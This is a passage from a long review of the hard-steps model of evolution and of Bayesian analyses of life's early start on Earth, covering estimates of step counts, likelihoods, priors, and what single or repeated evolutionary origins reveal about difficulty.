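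In 1998, Hanson estimated a higher number of hard steps, seven to nine, by looking for major innovations in the fossil record and allowing for periods when evolution had to wait for the environment to change. He thought a typical hard step took about 0.3 billion years, which implies that Earth has only about that long left. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the remaining time at 0.8 to 1.3 billion years. If the remaining time is roughly exponentially distributed, as Hanson says, and averages 0.3 billion years, it has only about a 7% chance of lasting 0.8 billion years or more. In *Life Without Hard Steps?* (2025), Hanson gives a wider range of roughly three to nine steps.

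Because timing doesn't reveal how hard the steps were, Hanson estimates their difficulty from the fact that no civilisation has visibly spread from any of the 10^22 or so stars around us. He counts nine biological steps and two one-off chances, which are getting the right kind of planet and surviving long enough to spread. If each of the eleven cut the odds by a factor of 100 on average, they would explain why the universe looks empty. A biological step that hard would have a typical waiting time of about 30 billion years.

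Some writers also take the spacing of events in the fossil record as support for the model. Carter, following the palaeontologist William Schopf, lists six candidates:

- the origin of life, at an unknown early date
- cyanobacteria, which make oxygen by photosynthesis, about 3.5 billion years ago
- eukaryotes, whose cells have nuclei, perhaps 2.5 billion years ago
- sexual reproduction, about 1.2 billion years ago
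- large multicellular animals, about 0.6 billion years ago
- human civilisation, now.

The gaps between the last five steps range from 0.6 to 1.3 billion years, and about a billion years remain. This is more regular than the model predicts, because the gaps should be equal only on average. With six steps in 6 billion years, the shortest of the seven stretches would average about 120 million years and the longest more than 2 billion. The four gaps and the time remaining would all be at least 0.6 billion years on only about 1.6% of successful planets.

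The most likely explanation for the regular spacing is that people chose the events partly for it. Hanson says he searched the record for roughly equally spaced innovations, and biologists have many transitions to choose from. The spacing is therefore weak evidence that the events were hard steps.

### Estimating the rates

Most of these studies assume that the steps were hard and estimate how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do the reverse. They fix the number of steps and use the date of each to estimate its rate, without assuming in advance that it was hard. Their corrected likelihood is

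(probability density of the observed waiting times) / (probability of finishing all the steps within the window)

The likelihood of the observed dates, given that all n steps finished within time T, is the probability density of those dates divided by the probability that all the steps finish in time. Both quantities depend on the rates, and the division corrects for the selection effect. As the typical waiting times become very long, both shrink in proportion, so the ratio approaches n!/T^n instead of zero. The dates therefore can't rule out slow steps, however slow they are.

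For each step, the prior gives equal weight to every factor of ten in the typical waiting time, from 10^−14 billion years, roughly the time bacteria take to divide, to 10^10 billion years. One version has three steps: the origin of life 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes 1.8 billion years ago, and intelligence now. The window for completing them opened 4.2 billion years ago and lasts 5.2 billion years. For each level listed, the table gives the probability that the chance of completing all three steps within the window is above that level.

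| Chance of success on an Earth-like planet | Prior probability | Probability given the dates |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 27% | 0.2% |
| More than 1 in 10^12 | 51% | 6% |
| More than 1 in 10^24 | 84% | 30% |

The dates reduce the odds that the chance is above 1 in 100 by a factor of about 170. They rule out very fast steps, and the reduction is large because the prior covers so many fast rates. The 70% probability that the chance is below 1 in 10^24 depends much more on where the prior stops. If the longest typical time in the prior were a trillion years, no combination of rates could bring the chance below about 1 in 40 million.

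Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this, and work out how restrictive the prior would have to be to change their conclusion. In the three-step version, the longest typical time the prior allows would have to be about 40 billion years to leave even a 10% probability that the chance of success is above 1 in 10. They regard such a limit as unrealistic, because a step that needs one exact combination of N two-way choices becomes harder in proportion to 2^N.

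Their analogy is a protein of 300 amino acids, which has over 10^285 possible shapes. A random search would take far longer than the age of the universe to find the right one. Real proteins fold within seconds because evolution has selected sequences that are drawn towards their folded shape. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that no prior evolution had made the first life easier to produce. That is a fair reason to allow extremely long times for the origin of life, but a weaker one for eukaryotes and intelligence, which arose after natural selection had begun. For these, they cite more speculative obstacles, such as the difficulty of absorbing another cell without the machinery that only eukaryotes have.

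An earlier date for a step would be only weak evidence that the step was easy. Even if eukaryotes had existed 3 billion years ago, the typical waiting time for them to evolve could still be more than a trillion years. Finding that a step had happened twice independently would be far more informative, because a second occurrence would be extremely unlikely if the rate were very low.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) would also overturn the result. It weights hypotheses by their number of observers, which multiplies the probability of each set of rates by the chance of finishing within the window. The correction divides by that same chance, so the two cancel and leave the ordinary likelihood, which rules out extremely slow steps. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that SIA would undermine their conclusion, but set it aside because it also favours huge universes. Neal's argument suggests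 that this objection has less force when the question is about density.

The model also applies to other stars. Red dwarfs, which are small and dim, can last a trillion years. If their planets were as suitable as Earth and stayed habitable throughout, the t^n rule would make them between 10^4 and 10^10 times as likely as Earth to produce intelligent life, depending on the number of steps. It would then be very surprising to find ourselves orbiting a star like the Sun. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that something makes red dwarf planets at least 10,000 times less suitable. Waltham similarly concludes that something limits habitability around stars below about 0.65 solar masses. He suspects the cause is that planets close enough to be warm always keep the same side facing the star. Strong evidence that red dwarf planets suit complex life would therefore count against the hard-steps model,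 or against the assumption that we are typical observers.

### Extinctions, delays and other routes

The simple model assumes that steps are permanent. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) let disasters undo them. One version has six hard steps, each with an expected wait a thousand times as long as the window. A disaster before the third step is complete sends evolution back to the start.

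If disasters strike about 100 times per window, a planet can succeed only if the second and third steps follow very quickly after the first. The overall timing on successful planets then resembles that of a planet with only four hard steps, so counting well-spaced events would underestimate n. Short gaps would also no longer show that a step was easy.

The effect can also appear late in history. If more complex life is more vulnerable, hard steps have to come at shorter and shorter intervals, and observers will see evolution speeding up towards the present. Hanson had concluded from the simple model that our ancestors passed at most one hard step in the last 100 million years. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's result weakens that conclusion, because several hard steps could have happened close together in recent history.

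Disasters might explain our late arrival without any hard steps, if events such as gamma-ray bursts (intense flashes of radiation from space) kept interrupting evolution until they became rarer. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall test a version with five easy steps, which would give a 97% chance of success within the window if there were no disasters. In that version, steps that disasters don't affect happen early. This fits Earth poorly, because gamma-ray bursts mainly threaten life on land and in shallow water, yet eukaryotes took well over a billion years to evolve in the oceans. The fossil record also lacks repeated cycles in which large-brained land animals evolved and were wiped out.

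Built-in delays have the opposite effect on the estimate of n. After cyanobacteria began to make oxygen, chemicals in the air and oceans absorbed it for hundreds of millions of years, and life that needed plenty of oxygen had to wait. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, adds periods during which the next step can't happen. If these total Δ, only T − Δ is left for the random waits, and the average date of the last step becomes

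(nT + Δ) / (n + 1)

Watson allows about 0.5 billion years between oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the rise of oxygen in the atmosphere, and at least another billion for eukaryotes to transform the environment. Assuming a total delay of 1.5 billion years lowers his best estimate from four hard steps to between two and three. These would be oxygen-producing photosynthesis, probably the origin of eukaryotes, and the emergence of humans.

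Longer delays leave room for even fewer hard steps. If the window is 5.5 billion years, the best estimate falls to one step with delays of 3.3 billion years and to none with delays of 4.4 billion. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose an account with no hard steps, in which humans had to wait for the environment to become suitable. Hanson objects that it would then be a coincidence that the time Earth has left is about as long as the gaps between past transitions. But this coincidence is less surprising if people picked those transitions partly for their spacing.

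A late rise in oxygen wouldn't necessarily remove the hard steps. Carter calculates that if the window opened only when oxygen became plentiful, less than a billion years ago, it would last about 2 billion years. We would have arrived about halfway through, which again suggests one or two hard steps. He prefers to treat the rise in oxygen as a consequence of an earlier hard step, so that the longer window still applies.

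Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also test a version in which one transition could not happen until oxygen was high, 0.8 billion years ago, and intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates lived on land, 0.34 billion years ago. Fast rates become much more plausible, but rates that give intelligence less than a one in 10^12 chance of evolving still have over 60% of the probability. As before, that figure depends on a prior that allows for enormous waiting times.

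The model also works if evolution could have taken many paths to intelligence. Hanson's post *New Hard Steps Results* describes work by the statistician David Aldous, who allows a branching tree of paths with any mixture of difficulties. The first branch to succeed at each point determines where evolution goes next. The hard steps along the successful path still have similar durations. Extra paths can make intelligence much more likely, but we can't see this in the timing.

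Rates could also change as the number of organisms grows or the environment shifts. Aldous extends the result to steps whose rate starts at zero and rises steadily. Carter thinks more detailed corrections aren't worth making when the gaps vary so much.

### Steps with only one chance

We cannot use the model to detect a step that a planet gets only one chance to pass. Hanson calls this a "try-once" step, as opposed to a "try-try" step, where failure today leaves the chance of success tomorrow unchanged. Suppose a planet's early chemistry settles permanently into one of many states, and only a fraction q of planets end up in a state that can lead to intelligence. The chance of finishing by any date is then multiplied by q. But q cancels when we consider only the planets that succeeded, so observers see the same history whether q is one in two or one in 10^20.

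The genetic code could be an example. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall mention the speculative possibility that other codes would have been easier for early chemistry to produce but would have limited how complex life could become. Once life with such a code had spread, it might have left no room for a better one.

They model this as a race between a hard step and an evolutionary dead end. Suppose the step has an expected wait of a thousand windows, while a planet typically falls into the dead end within a hundredth of a window. Only about one planet in 100,000 takes the step first. Those that do must take it before the dead end, so their average wait is only about a hundredth of a window, or 55 million years on Earth. An easy step that almost every planet completes could have the same average.

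## What the early start of life on Earth shows

The origin of life seems to have come sooner after it became possible than any other candidate for a hard step. Zircon crystals show that Earth had liquid water about 4.4 billion years ago. According to *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* (2026), the oldest widely accepted evidence of life is 3.5 billion years old, and older signs are highly disputed. Some of these older signs would put life within 200 or 300 million years of the first oceans.

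Some scientists take life's early start on Earth as evidence that life starts easily, since events with a high rate tend to happen early. After a 2016 report of 3.7-billion-year-old fossils in Greenland, the geologist Abigail Allwood wrote that life is "not a fussy, reluctant and unlikely thing". The astrophysicist Charley Lineweaver told Physics World that life's rapid appearance is probably the best data we have on how likely life is elsewhere.

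Life's early start on Earth is hard to interpret because observers need time to evolve after life begins. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) explains this problem before arguing that the evidence now overcomes it. Suppose evolution always takes 3.7 billion years to get from the first life to people who can date rocks, and that Earth will stay habitable for another 0.9 billion years. Life then had to begin between 4.4 and 2.8 billion years ago for observers to evolve on Earth at all. A start 3.7 billion years ago is near the middle of that range, so it would be unsurprising even if life hardly ever begins.

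### The biogenesis lottery

Lineweaver and Davis (2002) made the first formal estimate in *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life is Common...?* They compare planets to gamblers who buy a lottery ticket every day. Someone picks a gambler at random from those who won within twelve days and learns that he won within the first three. His early win suggests that winning is fairly easy, even though he was chosen only from winners.

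For planets, one "day" is 600 million years, the paper's upper limit on how long life took to appear on Earth. The chance that life begins in that time is q. If q is 30%, then 32% of the planets that have life by the time they reach Earth's present age got it in their first 600 million years. If q is 3%, 14% did. An early start therefore favours the higher value of q by a factor of 2.3.

To leave time for observers to evolve, Lineweaver and Davis assumed for their main result that life had to begin within two of these periods. The likelihood of an early start is then

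q / [1 − (1 − q)²] = 1 / (2 − q)

They concluded, with 95% confidence, that life begins on more than 13% of Earth-like planets within about the first billion years.

Nearly all of this confidence comes from the prior, which gives equal weight to every value of q between 0 and 1. Without any evidence, that prior implies with 95% confidence that life begins on more than 9.75% of planets within two periods. The date of life on Earth raised this lower limit only to about 13%. The likelihood is 1/2 when q is close to zero and 1 when q is 1, so an early start can't favour one value of q over another by more than a factor of two.

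Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, identified the prior as the problem. It gives no more weight to values of q between 0 and 0.02 than to values between 0.49 and 0.51, so possibilities such as one in a million get almost none. Brewer instead gave equal weight to every factor of ten in the typical waiting time for life. If life took 250 million years to appear, the likelihood peaks at a typical wait of that same length and levels off at about a sixth of its peak for very long waits. The date therefore can't rule out a typical wait, however long. Brewer writes that if life is extraordinarily rare, we would have to be moderately lucky, but "not obscenely so", to see such an early start.

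The astronomers David Spiegel and Edwin Turner came to the same view in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*. In their model, the likelihood ratio between a very high rate and a very low one is roughly

(time in which life could have begun and still led to us by now) / (time in which it did begin)

In the optimistic case, life began within 200 million years of an available 3 billion, so the ratio of available time to time taken is 15. In the conservative cases, life took up to 800 million of an available 900 million years, and the ratio is only 1.1. Even in the optimistic case, a prior that gives equal weight to each tenfold range of rates, from one origin per trillion years to one per million years, leaves a 12% chance that the rate is below one per billion years. With a prior that is uniform in the rate or in the waiting time, the result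 is almost identical to the prior.

### Did life have to start early?

Flambaum (2002) raised a different objection in *Comment on "Does the rapid appearance of life on Earth..."* He estimates that evolution from the first organisms to humans took about ten crucial steps. If those steps take a long time, life has to start early for humans to have evolved by now, however improbable that start was.

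Lineweaver and Davis (2003), in *On the Non-observability of Recent Biogenesis*, replied that observers must find that life began long ago, but they need not find that it began soon after their planet became habitable. If life had taken a billion years longer to appear, people might have arrived a billion years later and measured Earth's age as 5.6 billion years instead of 4.6. This point is fair if Earth will stay habitable for long enough, and they assumed it would do so for about 2 billion more years, give or take 1 billion. If Earth has only 0.9 billion years left, a billion-year delay would have left too little time for humans to appear.

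They also used the hard-steps result that each hard step should take about as long, on average, as the time left over. By their figures, life took 0.1 billion years to appear and 2 billion remain, which suggests that the origin of life was one of the easier steps. In the hard-steps model, a first step that short relative to the time left occurs on about 5% of successful planets (0.1/2.1). If the origin of life took 0.2 billion years and 0.9 billion remain, the share rises to 18%, so the mismatch is no longer very surprising.

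### Estimating both rates together

Spiegel and Turner had to assume a fixed minimum time for intelligence to evolve. In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, Kipping (2020) treats that time as another unknown. In his model, life begins at one constant rate and, once it exists, intelligence arises at another. Both must happen within a window T of 5.304 billion years, which is the 4.404 billion since the oceans formed plus 0.9 billion still to come. The geological record gives only a latest date for the origin of life, because life must have existed before it left the traces we have found. The time from the first oceans to the earliest of those traces is t.

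Very fast evolution of intelligence is out of the question, given how long it took here. If intelligence is slow, the comparison between fast and slow abiogenesis is simple:

1. If life starts almost immediately, intelligence is about equally likely to arrive at any time in the window. The probability density for its arriving now is 1/T.
2. If life is slow as well, all pairs of waiting times that add up to less than T are about equally probable. These pairs fill a triangle with an area of T²/2, so each has a density of 2/T².
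3. On Earth, life began at some point in the first t years and intelligence arrived now. Adding up the possible starting dates gives a density of 2t/T².
4. Dividing the first result by the third gives the odds in favour of fast abiogenesis, if the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand:

T / (2t)

Kipping uses a slightly different setup but gets the same formula, T/(2t), provided that Earth stays habitable for at least another t years. If life didn't have to start early enough to leave time for intelligence, the ratio would be T/t, so in this model the selection effect only halves the odds. If intelligence evolves faster than the slow limit assumes, an early start is less necessary and the odds rise. Kipping therefore calls T/(2t) a minimum.

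| Earliest evidence of life | Age (billion years) | t (billion years) | Minimum odds for fast abiogenesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in Australia | 3.465 | 0.939 | 2.8 |
| Fossil microbial structures in Greenland | 3.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Carbon isotopes in a zircon | 4.1 | 0.304 | 8.7 |
| Last universal common ancestor | 4.2 | 0.204 | 13.0 |

In 2020, Kipping used only the first and third of these dates. He also found odds of about 3:2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again if Earth's history were rerun, which is very weak evidence. The 2025 paper adds the last date, that of the most recent common ancestor of all known life. This takes the odds favoring fast abiogenesis past 10:1, a conventional threshold for "strong" evidence. Crossing that threshold matters less than the paper's title suggests, because someone who started at even odds would be 90% confident in fast abiogenesis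 at 8.7:1 and 93% confident at 13:1.

Kipping then tries to bring the odds back below 10:1. If the biosphere has 1.8 billion years left, as a recent model suggests, the odds rise to 15:1. They are at least 11.3:1 however much time remains. An unknown civilisation 350 million years ago, when coal forests covered much of the land, would lower that minimum to 10.4:1, and one 535 million years ago, at the start of the Cambrian explosion of animal life, would lower it to 10.0:1.

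*Does Life's Rapid Appearance Imply a Martian Origin?* explores the possibility that life appeared early on Earth because it came from somewhere else. Mars is smaller and could have cooled sooner, so Kipping considers the case where it had oceans about 100 million years before Earth did. Life would then have had longer to begin, which lowers the minimum to 9.0, or to 10.5 with the longer-lived biosphere.

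### Two assumptions that matter more

These checks leave alone the assumption that only one slow step followed the origin of life. Flambaum's objection was that there may have been many. If m hard steps had to follow, the same reasoning gives odds of roughly T/[(m + 1)t], because a slow origin of life then has to fit into the window alongside all the others. With the ancestor's date, the exact figures are:

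| Hard steps after the origin of life | Odds for fast abiogenesis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 2.9 |

Watson's earlier best guess of four hard steps, including the origin of life, corresponds to the second row. Kipping's minimum therefore applies only to his two-step model. If there were more steps, the early date still favours fast abiogenesis, but the evidence falls short of what he calls strong.

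The formula also assumes that life could have begun at any time in the window. Lineweaver and Davis acknowledged that their argument would fail if life could only begin early, for instance because it needed the heat and chemical disturbance caused by the meteorite bombardment of the young Earth. Life would then have begun early on every inhabited planet, however rare such planets were. If only the first 500 million years were suitable, Kipping's ratio of 13:1 would fall to about 2.3:1.

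*A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* offers some support for the longer window. In its model, Earth could have stayed habitable for billions of years without life, and its conclusions endorse Kipping's inference. But a planet can stay warm and wet enough for organisms after it has lost the conditions that produce them. Nobody knows what those conditions were, so it is hard to say how long they lasted.

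Kipping cautions that Earth-like conditions may be extremely rare, in which case life could start quickly on planets like ours and still be scarce in the universe. Spiegel and Turner add that if the rate at which life starts varies from planet to planet, an early start on Earth would tend to make the average rate look higher than it is, because most observers live where the rate is high.

### How old is the last common ancestor?

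The other caveat is that the ancestor's date may be wrong. Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues estimated it with a molecular clock in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (2024). A molecular clock estimates how long ago related genes diverged from the number of differences between them and an estimated rate at which differences accumulate. They chose genes that had duplicated before the common ancestor lived. Both copies passed down through the same later lineages, so each split between two groups of organisms appears twice in the gene tree and must have the same date both times. Each fossil therefore constrains the tree in two places.

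The method gives an age of about 4.2 billion years, with a range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion. Putting the ends of this range into Kipping's formula gives minimum odds of 8.4:1 and 36:1. His own 68% interval is narrower, from 9.9:1 to 18.4:1. The claim that the odds exceed 10:1 whatever the lifespan of the biosphere therefore holds for the central date, but not for every date in the range.

Moody and colleagues also infer that the ancestor was already complex, with an early immune system and a genome of at least 2.5 million DNA letters encoding about 2,600 proteins, and that it lived among other microbes. If both the date and the reconstruction are right, life must have begun well before 4.2 billion years ago. A start 100 million years after the first oceans would raise Kipping's odds to about 27 to 1. But the ancestor's complexity can also be a reason to doubt the date, since evolution would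 have had to produce something like a modern bacterium within 200 million years of the first oceans, which Endres calls perplexing.

The rocks provide little independent support for the molecular-clock date. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution of the biosphere*, notes that no record remains of the environment in which life emerged, and warns that non-biological processes can also affect the evidence. Clock and rock dates also differ for later events. Some molecular clocks place the origin of oxygen-producing photosynthesis between 3.5 and 3.2 billion years ago, whereas most of the geological evidence points to between 3.2 and 2.8 billion. An error of that size in the ancestor's age would lower Kipping's odds to below ten. SciTechDaily's *However life got started on Earth it didn't take long* gives the debated range for that age as 3.6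 to 4.3 billion years. If the clock is wrong, the odds return to 8.7 for anyone who accepts the carbon isotopes as evidence of life, and to about 3 for anyone who accepts only the undisputed fossils.

### How far the 2026 analysis disagrees

In 2026, Brewer and colleagues returned to the question using Full Indexical Conditioning, their rule for reasoning from the existence of one particular observer. They conclude that the early date does not rule out pessimistic estimates of how common life is. If λ is the rate at which life begins, t its starting date and N the number of habitable planets, their likelihood is proportional to

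[1 − e^(−NλT)] × λe^(−λt) / [1 − e^(−λT)]

The first factor is the probability that life arises on at least one of the planets. It sets the rule's usual soft floor, here at a rate of about 1/(NT). The rest is the probability density for life's starting date, given that it began within the window. In 2008, Brewer used the time from the first oceans to the present instead of T, treating our own date as background rather than evidence. Brewer and colleagues regard both versions as correct answers to slightly different questions. The two differ by at most a factor of 1.2 if Earth has 0.9 billion years left.

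Their likelihood omits the separate step to intelligence and treats t as the exact date on which life began. The second simplification is a weakness, because it penalizes very fast abiogenesis when older traces are merely missing. The evidence is still about as strong as in Kipping's analysis. With their t of 0.5 billion years and Kipping's window, the best-fitting rate is about 4 times as probable as an extremely slow one. If t is based on the common ancestor's date instead, the ratio is almost 10, which is close to Kipping's 13.

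The two analyses differ mainly in how they use such a ratio. Kipping compares two extremes, very fast and very slow abiogenesis, and the 13:1 ratio in favour of fast doesn't depend on how one spreads a prior over the rates. Turning that ratio into a probability that abiogenesis is fast still requires prior odds for the two extremes. Someone who thought slow abiogenesis 1,000 times more likely beforehand, perhaps because of the chemistry, would still favour it by 77 to 1. Brewer and colleagues estimate the rate rather than comparing extremes. A prior that gives equal weight to every factor of ten can then put most of its probability on slow rates, simply because there are so many factors of ten below one origin per habitable window.

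The table combines the two approaches, using Kipping's likelihood for slow intelligence, the ancestor's date, and a prior that gives equal weight to every factor of ten in the rate of origin, up to one origin per million years. "Slow" means a typical wait for life of more than ten habitable windows, so fewer than about one in ten Earth-like planets would ever have life. Spiegel and Turner interpret the first three limits, assuming one Earth-like planet per star.

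| Lowest rate allowed (per billion years) | Roughly equivalent to life arising | Chance that abiogenesis is slow, before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | once per 200 stars | 21% | 4% |
| 10^−11 | once per galaxy | 66% | 21% |
| 10^−22 | once in the observable universe | 81% | 37% |
| 10^−100 | once in a universe of about 10^100 stars | 95% | 74% |

In every row, the evidence lowers the odds of slow abiogenesis by a factor of about 7. This factor is lower than 13 because the alternatives now include intermediate rates as well as very fast ones. Kipping's claim that the early date favours fast abiogenesis is therefore compatible with Brewer and colleagues' claim that pessimistic rates remain possible. They disagree mainly about how probable those rates were before considering the evidence.

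Setting the lower limit at 1/(NT) makes it less arbitrary, because each row then corresponds roughly to a different size of universe. Someone who accepts the indexical rule, this kind of prior and Totani's 10^100 stars should therefore still think abiogenesis is probably slow. Neal's rule, which leaves out the selection of one observer, gives a likelihood proportional to λe^(−λt). This does fall towards zero at low rates, so the chance of slow abiogenesis is about 0.4% in the last three rows and lower in the first.

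## What single and repeated origins show about difficulty

The date when life began does not rule out very slow rates, but biologists can also count how many times an innovation evolved. Eyes that form images have evolved perhaps 40 times, and the biologist Ernst Mayr concluded that evolving them is "not at all improbable". Cells with nuclei seem to have evolved only once. An innovation that appears to have done so is called an evolutionary singularity, and biologists generally take it to have been unlikely, according to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. In 1986 the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed that a step can count as hard only if it happened just once.

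A short calculation shows how much a single origin can tell us. Suppose that separate origins of an innovation happen at random and independently, and that a planet like Earth has μ of them on average in the time available. If humans couldn't exist without the innovation, we were bound to find at least one origin. Given at least one, the probability of exactly one is

μ / (e^μ − 1)

| Average number of origins (μ) | Exactly one, given at least one | Two or more, given at least one |
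|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.95% | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% |
| 1 | 58% | 42% |
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 99.95% |

If an innovation arose only once, that is strong evidence that it isn't easy enough to arise ten times on a typical planet. But a single origin hardly helps us tell whether the innovation arises on about one planet in ten or one in 10^1000. Like the date of a step, a single origin can rule out very high rates but not very low ones.

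Even this limited conclusion assumes that further origins remained possible after the first and that we can tell whether they happened.

### Five candidates

Mills, Macalady, Frank and Wright question both assumptions. They surveyed the hard steps other researchers had proposed and took the five most popular as a working list: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. The average gap between these events is 0.84 billion years. The shortest gaps are 0.5 to 0.6 billion years and the longest 1.1 to 1.4 billion, depending on the dates used.

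They accept that this regular spacing makes the hard-steps model more plausible, though the spacing is open to the same doubt as that of Carter's six candidates. The average gap carries little information because it depends only on the first and last dates and the number of gaps.

Mills and colleagues propose that none of the five was hard. Rival lineages may have died out, the first lineage to succeed may have prevented others from following, and the necessary conditions may have arisen late in Earth's history. They present this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. *Evolving intelligent life took billions of years*, a plain-language summary of their case in The Space Review, also says that hard steps could still exist.

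### Lost rivals

The chloroplasts of plants and algae descend from a bacterium that another cell took in more than a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired something very similar from a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. Until biologists recognised this, they had long regarded the origin of chloroplasts as a unique event. We know of three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. Mills and colleagues point out that if *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would now recognise it as a second origin.

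Losses like this can change what a single origin shows. Suppose an innovation arises an average of ten times per planet, but each origin has only a one in ten chance of leaving descendants we can recognise. The average number of visible origins is then one. Given that we see at least one, the chance of seeing exactly one is 58%, compared with 0.05% if every origin left recognisable descendants. The palaeontologists David Raup and James Valentine estimated in 1983 that life could have started at least ten times with only one line surviving.

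Barrow and Tipler tried to guard against this by considering only traits that depend on many genes. A lineage is unlikely to lose such a trait without leaving some trace of it in its descendants. But this doesn't help if the lineage died out.

In *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, Vermeij (2006) looked for signs of lost origins. He compared 23 supposedly unique innovations with 55 that had evolved repeatedly and found the unique ones were significantly older. He also looked at groups that had independently evolved the same innovation fairly recently, such as the tooth on the shell that some marine snails use to attack prey. Among the groups with a fossil record, between half and three quarters had five or fewer species. Groups that small can easily go extinct, and after a billion years no evidence of them may remain.

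This makes lost origins a plausible explanation for many singularities, but the difference in age could have other causes. The oldest innovations include the genetic code, on which all later life depends. They may have been harder to produce than later innovations such as a snail's tooth, or they may have made it harder for rivals to become established. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* (2015) reports that Vermeij thought the pattern almost certainly reflected the difficulty of recognising ancient repeats, but the ages alone don't justify that much confidence.

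UC Davis' *Life, the Remake* lists human language among Vermeij's 23. Language is recent, so a billion years of lost fossils can't explain why only one species has it. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives, and that modern humans then drove the others to extinction. Researchers still debate whether this happened to the Neanderthals. Even if it did, Neanderthals and modern humans would hardly count as independent trials, because they shared a recent ancestor that already had a large brain.

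### Latecomers

A second origin might also fail because the first one succeeded. Charles Darwin suggested in a letter that any new living matter forming today would be "instantly devoured or absorbed". Ecologists call this dependence on arrival order a priority effect.

Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026), in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, study the ability to live on the energy of light, which arose exactly twice. One version uses chlorophyll and related pigments, and the other uses retinal, a pigment attached to a single small protein. Chlorophyll systems capture more energy from each photon, but their machinery is at least five times as heavy. In their model, chlorophyll gives more energy per unit of protein in dim light and retinal gives more in bright light, with the crossover at about a twentieth of full equatorial sunlight. This is close to the light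 level at which retinal becomes unusually common in the ocean.

A third system would start out inefficient and would have to compete with one of the existing two at every light level. The second system must have faced the same problem. Burnetti and colleagues think that retinal came first, and that early chlorophyll systems survived because they could also help turn carbon dioxide into living matter, which retinal systems can't do.

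The model explains well why a third system would fail, but it doesn't estimate how often new systems arise. Burnetti and colleagues suggest that the origin of life and of eukaryotes may also have been fairly probable events that shut out later attempts. But if the first origin always prevents a second, we will find exactly one whatever the value of μ. The likelihood ratio between easy and hard is then 1, so the single origin is no evidence either way. The two separate origins of living on light are better evidence that it was fairly easy to evolve.

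A successful innovation can also destroy the conditions that allowed it to arise. Life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, which photosynthesis later added. It is uncertain how well these explanations work for other singularities. Mills and colleagues report that the biologists Austin Booth and Ford Doolittle called one such proposal, that modern eukaryotes had outcompeted all their near-eukaryotic relatives, "ecologically naive".

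Complex multicellular bodies evolved in animals and in at least four other groups, including land plants and some fungi. Animals differ from the other groups in that their cells can swallow other cells, which cells with rigid walls can't do. Whether animals count as a unique origin or as one of at least five therefore depends on how narrowly one defines the innovation.

### Waiting for oxygen

Mills and colleagues' remaining explanation concerns dates. Oxygen became permanent in the atmosphere between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, about halfway through Earth's history. Eukaryotic cells probably needed some oxygen to evolve, between 0.001% and 0.4% of the present level. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need 53% to 59% of the present level, and Earth has reliably had that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of its history. Open fires need about 88%, and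 so does any industry based on combustion.

These thresholds would explain why humans didn't evolve two billion years ago even if no step was hard. They explain less about the other candidates for hard steps. Life and photosynthesis began without oxygen, so Mills and colleagues propose other conditions, such as the end of heavy meteorite bombardment or the cooling of the seas. The evidence for animals conflicts, because by some estimates there was enough oxygen hundreds of millions of years before the first animal fossils.

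A late rise in oxygen also doesn't explain why an innovation evolved only once. When an environmental barrier disappears, biologists generally expect the innovation to evolve at about the same time in several lineages that were already well placed for it. Mills and colleagues acknowledge this. To explain single origins, their account also needs either rival lineages that were later lost or priority effects.

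If the rise in oxygen was itself unlikely, the improbability has only moved from biology to geology. Some models suggest that once photosynthesis was producing oxygen, levels were bound to reach modern values eventually. But Mills and colleagues note that on a planet with a different mass or composition, oxygen might accumulate much more slowly or not at all.

Other planets could help test which steps were hard. If the origin of life is hard, few Earth-like planets will have atmospheres that show signs of life. If life starts easily but oxygen-producing photosynthesis is hard to evolve, many will have atmospheres like the early Earth's and few will have much oxygen. If none of the steps is hard, oxygen should be common on the older inhabited planets. These planets would not be in the sample because they had produced observers, as Earth is.

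### Two codes

*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) argues that two singularities, the genetic code and symbolic language, really were hard to produce. The genetic code matches each group of three RNA letters to an amino acid, the unit from which cells build proteins. Cells need machinery made partly of proteins to read the code, and they have to read the code to make those proteins. This argument goes further than Koonin's point that translation has no obvious use until its core parts exist.

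If C is the coded description and I is the machinery that interprets it, a working system has to satisfy two conditions at once:

I = f(C) and C = g(I)

Here f stands for building the interpreter from the description, and g for the processes by which the resulting organism preserves and copies the description. Prokopenko and colleagues call a transition an "algorithmic bottleneck" if it requires a symbolic code, an interpreter and a loop of this kind between them.

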